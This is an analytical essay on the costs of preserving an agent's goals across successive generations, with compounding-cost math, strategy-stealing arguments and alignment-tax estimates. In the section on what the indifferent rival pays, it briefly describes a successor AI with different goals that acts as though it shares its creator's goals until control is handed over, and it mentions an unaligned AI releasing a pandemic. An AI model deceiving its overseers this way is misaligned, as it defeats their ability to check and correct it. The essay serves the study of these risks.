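# One-time and recurring costs of goal preservation across generations of agents

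## The question and where it comes from

Goal preservation is an agent's effort to ensure that its later self, its copies and its successors pursue the goals it has now. An agent is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes over others, such as a person, an organisation or a capable AI system. An agent whose goals concern the distant future has a reason to preserve them, since it probably won't be the one acting by then. For example, somebody who wants a forest standing in three hundred years needs heirs who want it standing too. But goal preservation takes resources, and a rival who skips it can put those resources into growth. How much that matters in the long run depends largely on whether an agent has to spend them again at every handover or mostly just once.

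Suppose two agents, A and B, have the same wealth, skill and technology. Each has a design for a more capable agent and plans to hand over its resources and control to that agent. A wants the new agent to share its goals, so A tests the design, studies how the new agent would reason, and perhaps rejects a more powerful version because it can't tell what that version would do once in charge. B wants its successor to be powerful and doesn't care what the power is used for, so B switches on its new agent right away. Later, each new agent has a design for a still more capable one and faces the same choice.

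The new agent in each line is a *successor*, which may be a substantially modified version of the old agent. One step from an agent to its successor is a *generation*. If every agent in A's line spends resources to keep its successor's goals the same, the line is a *goal-preserving lineage*. B's line is an *indifferent lineage*. B is indifferent only to what its successors want, and it consistently prefers futures in which they are more numerous and influential.

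A succession need not involve building a new mind. People who give to charity while they are young, because they fear losing the wish to give later, are treating their future selves as successors they can't quite trust. The handicap comes from having goals one wants to keep, whether or not they are good. An agent that wants forests and an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible (the stock example of a capable AI with a worthless goal) both lose something if a successor's goals change, so both have a reason to check for drift.

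### Why the handicap might not exist

The best-known reason to think that A has nothing to fear from B is the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano framed it as a contest between humans and an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those of the people it was supposed to serve. He supposed that whatever such a system might do to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with comparable resources could do something analogous and end up with about as much flexible influence, meaning power that its holder can later use for whatever it happens to want. More generally, the assumption is that whatever strategy one agent uses to gain lasting influence, agents with other goals and similar resources can use an equivalent one.

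A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser competing with each other both need energy, matter, security and knowledge early on. The utilitarian can therefore do everything the paperclip maximiser does until one starts making happy minds and the other starts making paperclips. Although their goals differ completely, the difference doesn't affect who gets the resources. The assumption requires only that an equally good strategy be available, not that either agent literally imitate the other.

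The name comes from a proof in combinatorial game theory about certain symmetric two-player games in which an extra move can never hurt. Suppose the second player had a guaranteed win. Then the first player could make an arbitrary opening move, follow the second player's winning strategy from there, and also win, which is impossible because both players can't win. Struggles over the future aren't turn-based two-player games, and very little of the proof carries over except the appeal to symmetry.

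Christiano drew mathematical support from a different result, about contests over a fixed prize, which Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player *i* of *n* players picks an action *A<sub>i</sub>* and receives a share *s<sub>i</sub>*(*X*, *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A<sub>n</sub>*) of the prize, where *X* stands for facts about the world that nobody knows beforehand. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if the players swap places and take their actions with them, their shares swap in the same way.

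Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans hold the other 99%. Treat resources as players, so that the AI is a coalition of one player in every hundred. The humans split into 99 groups, each the same size as the AI, and each group independently chooses its actions from the same probability distribution that the AI uses. By symmetry, all hundred coalitions expect the same share, so the AI can expect at most 1% and the humans at least 99%, whatever *X* is. Taylor's theorem generalizes this to any whole number *k* above 1. A coalition that has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows what the others will do can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation.

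This result is weaker than the slogan suggests. It protects only majorities, and Taylor also proved that in some symmetric games a coalition of more than half the players can take nearly all the value, so minorities have no general guarantee. Even majorities don't always get their proportional share. A commenter pointed out that in some games, coalitions just short of two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the value. Taylor also noted a difficulty with copying. In the real world, an agent's best action depends on its circumstances, including its physical location, so it would have to copy how another agent turns circumstances into resources, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from the other agent's actions.

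For A and B there is a further gap, and it seems to me the decisive one.

The theorem counts the share of resources that goes to each *player*. If A copies B's moves exactly, including handing everything to an unchecked successor, A's line will hold as many resources as B's, but they will belong to an agent that may no longer want what A wanted. B loses nothing by this, because B wanted only a powerful successor. To preserve its goals, A has to add a step that B can skip, so the game is no longer symmetric.

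Christiano's post works through eleven ways the assumption could fail. Many of the usual objections concern differences between humans and machines. For example, an AI might release a pandemic that it would survive and its opponents would not, or human groups might squabble and obey laws that their AI opponent ignores. Those asymmetries would disappear if every serious competitor were an AI of equal ability, but the asymmetry between A and B would remain.

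### A one-time advantage

Christiano did consider a related asymmetry between agents that care a great deal about the long-term future and agents that care less. People spend much of what they have on the present. An AI that cares only about the far future would save and invest more, and so would have more influence over that future. Christiano thought this might give unaligned systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Once each side has set aside resources for the long term, both sides' resources can grow at the same rate.

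In the comments under the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai called this too glib. He wasn't sure that the advantage would come only once. Even if it did, he argued, we could still lose much of the potential value of the universe, particularly if people would conclude on reflection that they ought to have cared more about the long term all along. Simple arithmetic supports his second point. If two sides start level and one gains a single tenfold advantage, the other ends up with one eleventh of the total, about 9%, and stays there. That is a disaster for anyone who thinks the value of the future is roughly proportional to the share of it in good hands. A handicap that returns with each generation is a different kind of disaster, because the loser's share keeps shrinking toward zero.

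Christiano replied that he was worried about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future. His example, which is closer to B than anything about saving and investing, was that people might hand their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He considered this another failure of strategy-stealing that probably belonged in the post. He argued that even if somebody understands how to align AI systems, plenty of people may be busy with something else, and whatever values result will get a natural boost. This is effectively an indifferent handover, although the people in his example do it inadvertently, while B does it on purpose.

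Dai also had a broader complaint about AI systems that defer to their users. He argued that a system that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's real goals with all its ability. One mistake he thought humans were prone to is failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that he had in mind preferences such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leave the system free to choose the means. Dai thought this stretched the notion of a short-term preference well beyond Christiano's earlier writing, and they didn't settle the disagreement. It matters here because keeping a human in a position to correct the system is one way of preserving goals, and Dai worried that this slows down whoever does it.

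### The argument in three steps

None of that exchange isolates the cost of checking successors. A later argument does, and it goes back and forth in three steps.

The question begins with the idea that competition favours some values over others. Agents that like hard work and expansion will tend to outgrow agents that like leisure, and eventually most agents will be the hard-working, expanding kind.

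The reply is the strategy-stealing argument again, this time applied to patient agents. A sufficiently sophisticated agent that values leisure can foresee that taking it now would put it behind its rivals. It can work as hard as they do for as long as the competition lasts and take its leisure afterwards, so its taste for leisure needn't put it at a disadvantage in the meantime. If every agent can do this, competition no longer selects for particular values. It still selects for good strategies, but agents with any values can adopt those.

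The objection to this reply is that "afterwards" may be very far off. The agent that finally enjoys the leisure will be a remote successor of the one that saved for it, and the plan works only if that successor still wants leisure. The reply therefore assumes that an agent can secure its successors' goals without using any resources. If it can't, then agents with some values have to give up more than others after all, and those that are happy for any successor to have power give up the least.

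This question matters beyond unusual situations, because any agent that means to influence the distant future has to pass through many successions. If new designs arrive quickly, the advantage of trying them recklessly grows. The orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any level of ability could in principle have any goal, doesn't settle the question. Two minds could both be possible even if one would find it harder than the other to build successors it is satisfied with.

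At least one philosopher who asks whether good values can survive competition independently identified the same weak point in 2025. He listed several ways strategy-stealing can fail. One is that some agents may care less about value drift, the gradual change of goals over time, and so save the resources others use to prevent it. Others are moral constraints that a ruthless rival ignores, frail humans whom only one side has to protect, and "locust-like" values whose holders want only to grow and consume. Agents with locust-like values gain an edge if wasting resources speeds up expansion, which depends largely on physics. A lineage indifferent to drift gains an edge whenever checking a successor takes any resources.

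### Three futures and two unknowns

The proponent of the three-step argument set it against three pictures of how advanced AI might develop.

In one scenario, a single AI system improves itself far beyond all rivals. Along the way it works out how to change its own design without changing its goals, and from then on it arranges the future to suit those goals. In a second, improvement spreads across an economy of AI systems that design their successors, which design successors in turn, and each passes on its values perfectly. The initial mixture of values then shapes everything later. In a third, the economy is the same, but the systems don't pass on their values perfectly. Values keep changing, partly because of where they started, partly through random drift, and partly because some compete better than others.

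The proponent of this last picture claimed only a probability of more than 30% that competition continues to shape values indefinitely, at least to some degree. The essay's conclusion was slightly stronger, that continued competition is at least about as likely as the alternatives. Both estimates are one person's judgement of the arguments, not results from a model or data set, and were meant to persuade readers who had put the probability close to zero.

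The pictures differ in both the cost of checking successors and the presence of rivals. Under perfect delegation, agents can compete indefinitely without their values changing, because checking a successor costs nothing. With a single dominant system, checking could be costly every time and still hardly matter, because no rival is left to exploit the delay. Competition erodes stable goals only where the cost persists and a rival can take advantage of it.

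Both conditions are open to doubt. Checking might be hard the first time and take almost no effort afterward, as one early critic of the argument insisted, or each new kind of mind might bring the difficulty back. Competition might also end early, because a single authority stops it or because whoever holds resources can easily defend them. A lineage that loses a hundredth of its growth at each succession can absorb the loss over three generations but not over a thousand. The argument therefore depends on whether the cost of goal preservation recurs and how many generations competition lasts.

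## What keeping its goals costs an agent at each succession

A's handicap consists of several costs, some of which recur far more often than others. This section traces them through one succession, from the day A has a design for a more capable agent to the years after it hands over control. In this example, A is the agent that wants a forest to be standing in three hundred years.

People who build AI systems call a similar cost the alignment tax, meaning whatever extra it takes to get a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from inside OpenAI, splits it into lost performance, development expenses (researchers' time, computing, payments to people who rate the system's answers) and the calendar time between having a trained model and having one fit to release. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, made nearly the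 same distinction, between competing on performance, cost and date. Both schemes describe what a builder gives up, but how often the builder gives it up matters more for a long line of successors.

### From design to release

Before A can check a new design, it has to learn which features of a mind determine what that mind will pursue once it is in charge, and how to tell an agent that wants forests from one that plants trees only while somebody is watching. A can reuse this knowledge on later designs without repeating the research, so the research is a one-time cost for each method. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that if a single method worked at every level of ability, the whole search for it would be a one-time cost. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and A has to do new research whenever the old methods fail on a new design.

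In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) combines up-front research and the cost of applying it into one running total, reasoning that the two are probably linked. We should separate them when comparing A with B, because A can spread the cost of research over all its later successors, while each inspection covers only one successor.

A needs that inspection once per design. In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) lists many things it might involve for a project that hurries where it can but still wants a better than 25% chance of success. The project might build a second AI, trained on different data, to look for problems in the first. Before letting the system act, its programmers might talk with it at length about what it expected to happen next, while colleagues slowed it down and read its internal workings. They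 would also have to check far more than turned out to be necessary, since a builder who doesn't know in advance that the O-rings are the part of the Space Shuttle that will fail can't reserve the extra care for them.

A larger successor doesn't necessarily cost more to inspect. OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, most of the expense didn't depend on the model's size, and a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about the same effort. This is one company's experience with early models, and training a model to be helpful is much less demanding than establishing what it would do with unchecked power. Still, it suggests that the cost depends more on the number of designs than on their size.

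Checking also takes time, and spending more money shortens it only partly, because many steps depend on the results of earlier ones. For InstructGPT and similar systems, people wrote example answers and trained the model on them. They then compared the model's new answers, trained a second model to predict those comparisons, and used the second model to train the first one further. Yudkowsky expected that some careful designs would also require a person to approve every major event, and such a system can go no faster than that person.

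Delay comes once per design too, but its price depends on how good the design is. A isn't idle in the meantime. The old agent carries on, and A loses only the difference between its growth and the growth the new one would have brought. Suppose A and B start level with equally good designs, and checking makes A wait *T* years longer than B. If resources double every *d*<sub>old</sub> years under the old agent and every *d*<sub>new</sub> years under the new one, A ends up with

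2<sup>−*T*(1/*d*<sub>new</sub> − 1/*d*<sub>old</sub>)</sup>

times what B has. Let the old agent double its resources in two years and the new one in one. Six extra months of checking then leave A with 84% of B's resources, and an extra year leaves it with 71%. An equally long check on a design that was barely an improvement would cost almost nothing.

Sometimes A's inspection of a powerful design is inconclusive because A can't understand the design, so A chooses a weaker one that it can understand. The lost capability may be the largest cost of keeping its goals, though no budget records it. The Arbital page gives examples involving components of a system. A careful project can't use an enormous neural network in a part of the system that has to stay intelligible, and its programmers must build by hand some abilities that a careless project would get by letting the AI improve itself. A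 makes the choice once per design, but the loss of capability lasts as long as the weaker successor is in charge.

This loss can be measured by how much extra computing the weaker system needs to match the stronger one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts it as a tax of 100% if the weaker system has to attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt. The proponent of the three-step argument conjectured that a completely new kind of mind might offer great gains but be harder to check. If so, A will tend to reject the designs that would have helped it most.

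### After the handover

A still faces costs after it releases the successor. A software agent can multiply by copying itself, which takes few resources and can be exact. But a thousand copies that spend years on different work will learn different things, and some may stop wanting forests. An agent that isn't sure they will all keep that goal, and has no reliable way to hold them to a common agreement, will make fewer copies or spend resources monitoring each one. Either way, the cost grows with the number of copies.

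Sending copies far away makes them even harder to watch. The proponent of the three-step argument compared this with countries whose colonies or mercenaries eventually broke with them. Some of those colonies became extremely influential, and on this view their reckless parent countries did too. The comparison is loose because it leaves out the colonies that failed, and because governments that sent settlers abroad usually meant to keep control of them. But it shows that A and B would judge the same event differently, since a breakaway colony is still a successor, which is all B asked for.

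Even an agent that never copies itself may have to limit what it learns and does to keep its goals. If those goals can shift as it learns, every new experience carries some risk of changing them. Some deeply religious people avoid learning things that might unsettle their faith. They give up knowledge to stay constant, much as the young donors sacrifice savings by giving early. Success can also change an agent's goals. Someone whose bold moves succeed will tend to make more of them, including some that change what they care about. These sacrifices are continuous and would persist even if nobody ever came up with another new design.

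### What B has to pay as well

Only part of this spending puts A at a disadvantage. *The case for a negative alignment tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, so its size depends on what the alternative also has to spend. B wants powerful successors, so before it switches on a new agent it has to test whether the design works and will keep working in situations nobody could test in advance. It also has to make sure that the new agent won't destroy B halfway through the handover or attack B's other successors. And it has to learn a little about what the new agent wants, because a brilliant successor that preferred to switch itself off would be as useless to B as to A.

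| Cost | How often A pays it | What B pays anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Research into checking goals | Once per method | Research into testing reliability |
| Inspection | Once per design | Tests that the design works and won't turn on B or its other successors |
| Delay | Once per design, at a price that rises with the improvement | The time those tests take |
| Rejecting better designs | Chosen once per design, then paid for as long as the weaker successor is in charge | Rejecting designs likely to fail or turn on it |
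| Limits on copying and dispersal | Per copy | Avoiding copies likely to fight one another |
| Limits on new experience | Continuously | Very little |

Yudkowsky estimated that an aligned system would take at least 50% longer to build than an unaligned one, or two years longer if that was less, given the same ideas and similar computing power. But he was comparing it with a rival that takes every possible shortcut, which B can't do. He reasoned largely by analogy with ordinary engineering, and B would face much of the extra work in his examples too. He remarked, for instance, that most of the cost of a rocket is in keeping it from exploding, and a builder who doesn't care where the rocket lands still has to pay for that. His figure, which is one person's judgement, is therefore not an estimate of A's disadvantage against B.

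The true extra cost could be small. To predict how a successor will behave in unfamiliar situations, B may have to study how the successor makes decisions, and the tools for that could also reveal the successor's goals. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the extra cost may even be negative, and there is some commercial evidence for this. Human evaluators on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. But GPT-3 was a text predictor that hadn't been trained to help, not a capable agent with rival goals. The result shows that training a system to do something useful can be well worth the expense, and B would pay for that training too.

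The harder case for A is a design that passes all of B's tests but has different goals. Suppose the new agent plans very well, protects its own security, gets along with its copies, and wants lakes where A wants forests. B would have no reason to reject it, but A stands to lose everything it cares about, and tests of competence won't reveal the problem. This is a consequence of strategy-stealing, because the more closely agents with different goals follow the same plan, the less their behavior reveals about those goals. An agent that wanted lakes would also have a reason to act as though it wanted forests until A had handed over control. A therefore has to look inside the new agent or create situations in which the difference would show, while B doesn't have to do either.

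The size of A's disadvantage therefore depends on how B tests its successor for reliability. If B has to understand the successor's reasoning, A and B do much of the same work. But trials of behaviour will probably often be enough for B, since an agent can be dependable at its work without anybody understanding why. In that case, A does almost all the work of reading goals.

### Difficult aims and costly goals

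A might also fall behind because of what it wants. An agent that wants forests won't burn them for fuel, even if the energy would help it expand. The philosopher who listed ways strategy-stealing could fail separated costs like this from ordinary alignment taxes, which come from the difficulty of pointing a capable system at a chosen goal. A cost that comes from the content of the goal would remain even if that difficulty disappeared.

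Real cases can mix the two. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions, became more widely used, though *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that the products differed in other respects too. If OpenAI lost customers who wanted images it was unwilling to produce, that loss came from its goal, but any customers it lost by blocking legitimate requests were lost because the system specified that goal imprecisely, and a more exact system could have kept them.

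Only the cost of pointing a successor at the goal bears on whether goal preservation becomes less costly with practice. That cost still depends on the goal's content, so two goal-preserving lineages may face different costs. Paperclips can be counted, so testing whether a successor wants more of them is probably easier than testing whether it wants people to flourish. B's exemption also comes from the content of its goal, since B can point its successor carelessly and still succeed.

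### Who pays for the research

Once someone discovers a method of checking goals, others can read about it, buy it or steal it. If ten goal-preserving lineages share the research equally, each does a tenth of the work. If one lineage does all the research and the rest copy it, that lineage falls behind them as well as behind B.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues for sharing alignment research freely, because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned with humanity. That makes sense for builders who want roughly the same thing. It is less obvious for agents with opposed goals, since a paperclip maximiser could use A's method to keep its own successors maximising paperclips. A has less to fear from B getting the method, because B has no use for most of it. B would benefit only from any parts that also help test reliability, which it would no longer have to develop itself.

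Copying a method barely reduces the other costs. Each lineage still has to inspect its own designs, wait for the results, reject designs it can't understand, and monitor its own copies. Lineages could also reduce inspection by adopting a common design and setting their goals separately, but this requires a design whose goals can be changed without affecting anything else.

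## How one-time, repeated and shrinking costs add up

Because growth compounds, a small cost that A incurs at every succession can eventually do more damage than a large one-time cost. The model below is an illustration made for this reference, with invented percentages, and it leaves out nearly everything except the arithmetic.

Let A's and B's lineages start level. In each generation, B's lineage multiplies its resources by some growth factor, say 2. A's lineage has the same opportunities but loses a fraction *c<sub>k</sub>* of that factor in generation *k* because of what it spends on goal preservation. If *c<sub>k</sub>* is 10%, A's resources grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. Only A's extra cost counts, so the model ignores anything that B has to pay for as well. After *n* generations, the size of A's lineage relative to B's is

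*R<sub>n</sub>* = (1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *c*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *c<sub>n</sub>*).

The growth factor cancels out, so it could be 2 in one generation and 50 in the next without changing the ratio. Population geneticists use the same calculation to compare a mutant with the ordinary form of an organism. Chevin (2010) explains in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* that the ratio of the two types' growth factors determines how the balance between them shifts, provided that neither type affects the other and crowding doesn't change the ratio.

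### Single, constant and shrinking costs

The table gives A's size relative to B's under five schedules of costs.

| Cost to A | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, once | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1% in every generation | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 10% in every generation | 0.35 | 0.00003 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
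| 10%/*k*² in generation *k* | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10%/*k* in generation *k* | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

After ten generations, a 1% cost in each generation leaves A with almost the same resources as a single 10% cost would, so A's resources at that point don't show which kind of cost it had. After 1,000 generations, A would still have 90% of B's resources with the single cost, but practically nothing with the repeated one.

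The two shrinking costs are also easy to confuse, because both look like a lineage getting better at checking its successors. Under 10%/*k*², A loses 10% in the first generation, 2.5% in the second and about 1.1% in the third, and its relative size levels off near 0.84. Under 10%/*k*, A loses 10%, then 5%, then about 3.3%, and only 0.1% in the hundredth generation, but its relative size keeps falling towards zero.

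The ratio falls very slowly. It only halves between a thousand generations and a million, and halving it again would take until roughly a billion. At a ratio of 0.24, A still holds about 19% of what the two lineages own. The ratio approaches zero only if the competition never ends, and few people think it will last for a million successions.

### Why getting cheaper isn't enough

Whether shrinking costs eventually stop mattering depends on their sum over all generations. If the sum is finite and no single cost takes everything A has, A's relative size stays above some fixed level greater than zero. If the sum is infinite, A's relative size falls to zero.

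If the costs have a finite sum, the costs remaining after some generation must total less than one half, since otherwise the sum would not converge. Two successive costs *a* and *b* multiply A's relative size by (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + *ab*, which is at least 1 − *a* − *b*. Together they take no more than their sum, because the second applies only to what the first left. MathWorld's *Weierstrass Product Inequality* extends this to any number of costs by adding them one at a time. The remaining costs can therefore never take more than half of the relative size A had after that generation. That size was above zero, because only finitely many costs had applied and each had left some of it.

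Now suppose that the sum is infinite. For any cost *c*, 1 − *c* is at most *e*<sup>−*c*</sup>, because the curve *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> touches the line 1 − *x* at zero and lies above it everywhere else. Multiplying these inequalities together gives

*R<sub>n</sub>* ≤ *e*<sup>−(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c<sub>n</sub>*)</sup>.

As the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, so *R<sub>n</sub>* must too. Balázs uses this step in *A product-sum lemma*, in a short proof of the same rule for costs that shrink towards zero. Costs that don't shrink towards zero have an infinite sum, so the rule covers them too.

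The costs of 10%/*k*² add up to about 16.4%. By the two inequalities, A must end up with between 83.5% and 85% of B's resources, however long the competition lasts. The costs of 10%/*k* have no finite sum, because every doubling of the number of generations adds at least another 5%. The costs in generations 3 and 4 are at least 2.5% each, or 5% together. In generations 5 to 8 they are at least 1.25% each, which is 5% again, and generations 9 to 16 also add at least 5%.

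A cost is amortized if A can spread it over so many generations that it stops mattering. The rule shows that a cost can keep falling forever without being amortized. If a cost falls by a fixed proportion each time the number of generations doubles, that proportion has to be more than half for the cost to be amortized. A cost of 10%/*k*² meets this condition because it falls by three quarters with each doubling, but 10%/*k* doesn't because it falls by exactly half. A cost that starts at 10% and falls by a fifth with each doubling would leave A with about 4% of B's resources after 100 generations, even though it would look to A like steady progress.

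### Fixed bills and proportional ones

The percentages obscure the fact that A's resources are growing. Suppose that every check uses the same absolute amount of resources, equal to a tenth of what A started with, and that whatever A has left doubles before the next check. At the time of the first check, A could cover the second by setting aside 5% of its starting resources, and the third by setting aside 2.5%. All the checks together therefore take the equivalent of 10% + 5% + 2.5% + …, or 20%, of A's starting resources. A's relative size approaches 0.80 but never falls below it, even though the total amount A uses on checks grows without limit.

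A recurring cost compounds only if it grows as fast as the lineage. Inspecting a design takes about the same work whether the successor will run one factory or a million, and experience with InstructGPT suggested that the size of the model hardly mattered either. The cost of inspection could therefore become negligible as A grows, unless each new design is so much harder to inspect that the cost grows as fast as A does. The cost of monitoring, by contrast, grows with the number of copies. Rejecting a better design slows the growth of everything A owns.

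If this is right, the visible inspection budget is probably the least of A's worries.

The argument works only if resources grow quickly. If they grow by just 1% a generation, a fixed cost of 1% of A's starting resources each generation uses up all of that growth, so A's resources never increase.

### Delay

Delay needs its own calculation because comparing the lineages generation by generation hides it. Suppose each lineage doubles its resources every generation. B's generations take 10 months. A's take 11, because its resources stop growing for a month while it checks the new agent. After ten generations, both lineages have grown to 1,024 times their starting size, but B gets there in 100 months and A in 110. By month 110, B has doubled once more, so A is half of B's size. By month 220, A is a quarter of B's size.

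How fast A falls behind B depends on the difference between their growth rates, which can't be worked out from the fact that A grows at 91% of B's rate. If generations took 110 months for A and 100 for B instead, the ratio would still be 91%, but A would need 1,100 months to fall to half of B's size. Chevin found that researchers in experimental biology often made the mistake of reporting a mutant's fitness as a ratio of growth rates. Researchers who want a figure per generation have to multiply the difference between the rates by a generation time.

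This can happen even if B does nothing to A. *Population genetics of cancer cell clones* describes how a faster-dividing line of cells in a tumour eventually overtakes a slower one, even though the two don't compete directly.

A single one-month delay leaves A about 7% behind B, since a month of growth at B's rate multiplies resources by 2<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 1.07. The gap doesn't widen after that, but A never closes it. If the delay recurs at every succession, A loses about 7% each generation, and ten such losses leave it with half of B's resources after 110 months. A loses less if the old agent keeps growing during the check.

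The loss from a delay depends on how long the delay is relative to the time A's resources take to double. If they double every month, a one-month check leaves A with half the resources it would otherwise have had. As the doubling time shrinks, A has to shorten its checks in the same proportion to keep the relative loss constant, and by more than that to reduce it. Delay is therefore harder to escape than a fixed inspection bill, because getting richer makes the bill relatively smaller but shortens a check only if money can buy a faster one.

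### The number of generations before competition ends

The outcome of an endless competition depends on whether the sum of A's costs is finite, but if the competition ends, the outcome depends on the costs A has incurred by then. A constant cost of 10% halves A's relative size in 7 generations, and a constant cost of 1% does so in 69. A cost of 10%/*k* in generation *k* takes about 530 generations.

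Whether a one-time cost is better for A than a recurring one depends on how long competition lasts. Suppose A can either spend 50% of its resources once on a perfect method of checking or spend 1% at every succession. If competition ends after 20 generations, the recurring cost leaves A with 82% of B's resources and the one-time cost leaves it with 50%. The perfect method is better only if competition lasts for 69 generations or more. An agent that doesn't know how long competition will last has to guess which option is better.

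A finite total cost can still leave A far behind B. Ten generations at a cost of 50% each, followed by free checking forever, would leave A with less than a thousandth of B's resources. A's relative size would never reach zero, but that would not satisfy someone who wanted forests on most of the land. Dai raised this kind of worry about one-time advantages in his exchange with Christiano.

### Safety tax functions

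People who talk about *solving* the alignment problem seem to imply that the spending will stop, while people who talk about *paying* an alignment tax seem to imply that it will go on forever. Cotton-Barratt reconciles the two views by letting the required spending vary with how powerful the technology is. He plots the level of safety *S* that would be enough to avert the danger from a technology as a function of its capability *C*.

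For what he calls a once-and-done problem, the curve rises until somebody finds a solution and then goes flat. One of his examples is fire-resistant materials, which builders can keep using in much larger buildings than anybody first had in mind. For an ongoing problem such as computer security, the curve keeps rising, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in. He adds that most problems are a mixture. Particular security holes often have clean fixes, and error-correcting codes solve the problem of garbled signals but make systems slightly less efficient for as long as they are used.

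If we measure *S* and *C* by the money or researcher-months that went into them, their ratio is the safety tax. Cotton-Barratt expects it to start low, because a weak technology isn't dangerous, and to peak while much of the safety research is still unfinished. At technological maturity there would be nothing important left to discover about capability or safety, so the tax would settle at a constant level, its asymptote. He says there could also be several peaks, or none higher than the asymptote.

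Applying this to the model also requires assuming that a lineage's gain over a generation is proportional to its spending on capability. Suppose B spends its whole budget on capability and doubles its resources each generation. A pays a 10% safety tax, which is 10 cents on safety for every dollar on capability, or one eleventh of its budget. A's resources then grow by a factor of 1.91 each generation, so *c<sub>k</sub>* is about 4.5%. At that rate, A has 63% of B's resources after 10 generations and about 1% after 100.

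Since *S* and *C* are running totals, A's current handicap depends on how steeply *S* is still rising, not on the ratio of the totals. If a problem only has to be solved once, *S* eventually stops rising and A's cost in each later generation is zero, although its total safety spending may still be large compared with its total capability spending. Even if *S* rises forever, A's relative size doesn't necessarily fall to zero. If *S* rises by a fixed amount per generation while *C* doubles, this is the fixed-cost case again, and the handicap has a limit. But A's relative size does fall to zero if *S* keeps rising in proportion to *C*, as it does whenever *S*/*C* levels off above zero.

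Cotton-Barratt was mainly interested in how hard it would be for everyone to coordinate on spending enough. He guessed that the height of the peak matters most, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and finally the asymptote. He thought a world that never has to pay more than 0.1% should manage fairly easily, but one that has to spend a thousand times as much on safety as on capability would need very serious coordination.

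When a lineage (A) races against an indifferent rival (B), the ranking can be reversed. Five generations at a cost of 50% leave A with 3% of B's resources. A permanent cost of 1% takes about 345 generations to do the same damage, and the damage keeps growing after that. The peak cost therefore matters more in a short race and the long-run level in a long one, which fits Cotton-Barratt's remark that competition needs time to have an effect. Suddenness has no effect in the model, because the order in which A incurs its costs doesn't change their combined effect.

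This also means that a problem an engineer would call solved may not be solved for A. A permanent overhead of 0.1% sounds like nothing, but it leaves A with 37% of B's resources after 1,000 generations. (Error-correcting codes themselves are harmless in this respect, since B wants clear signals too.)

The forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes lowering the tax by using expensive, very safe systems only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which it puts at less than 1% of the total. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much as usual, the overall bill rises by 9%. If they cost twice as much, it rises by 1%. This is a real saving, especially in a short race, but the remaining cost is still constant. Handing everything to a successor is also clearly a catastrophic-risk task, so A can't save much there.

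### Paying too little

Checking a successor is a matter of degree, though the calculations so far treat it as either done or not done. Cotton-Barratt handles this by drawing a separate curve for each level of risk, with lower risk requiring more spending. He thinks the curves usually lie close together when people understand a problem well, and far apart when they have little idea how hard it is, as may be true of AI safety.

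The risk compounds in the same way as the cost. If each succession has a 1% chance of losing A's goals for good, the goals have a 90% chance of surviving 10 successions and a 37% chance of surviving 100. The finite-sum rule therefore also applies to the chances of failure. Both they and the costs must have finite sums for A's goals to have a chance above zero of keeping a lasting share of the world's resources.

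So A can't remove its disadvantage by lowering its standards. Spending an extra 1% of growth on checking is roughly worth it if that lowers the chance of losing the goals by more than one percentage point, and A should stop adding checks when it no longer does. Unlike B, which doesn't face this trade-off, A can at best minimize the sum of the growth it gives up and the chance of losing the goals in each generation.

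### Where the model is too simple

When A pays nothing, the ratio in the model stays constant, but this holds only if growth is steadily exponential. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers what might happen if growth kept accelerating after AI became as capable as people. An initial lead would then widen by itself. Forethought argues that a leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of world output this way, but only if it tried hard to.

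If a lineage's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that one with twice the resources grows at twice the rate, the disadvantage from a one-time cost grows over time. Suppose lineages A and B start with equal resources, but A pays a single cost of 10% at the start and B pays nothing. By the time B has grown tenfold, A has 47% of B's resources, and by the time B has grown a hundredfold, A has 8%. If this growth continued for long, A would fall far behind even if checking were free from the second generation onwards. Such growth can't continue forever, because the formula gives infinite resources after a finite time, but a brief burst would be enough to do A a lot of harm.

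The model also assumes that both lineages have the same luck, and correcting that assumption may favour A. Suppose B loses 90% of its resources in a disaster every tenth generation, and the 10% that A spends each generation also happens to protect it from those disasters. B is ahead for nine generations. After the tenth, B has 10% of what steady growth would have produced and A has 35%, so A is three and a half times as large.

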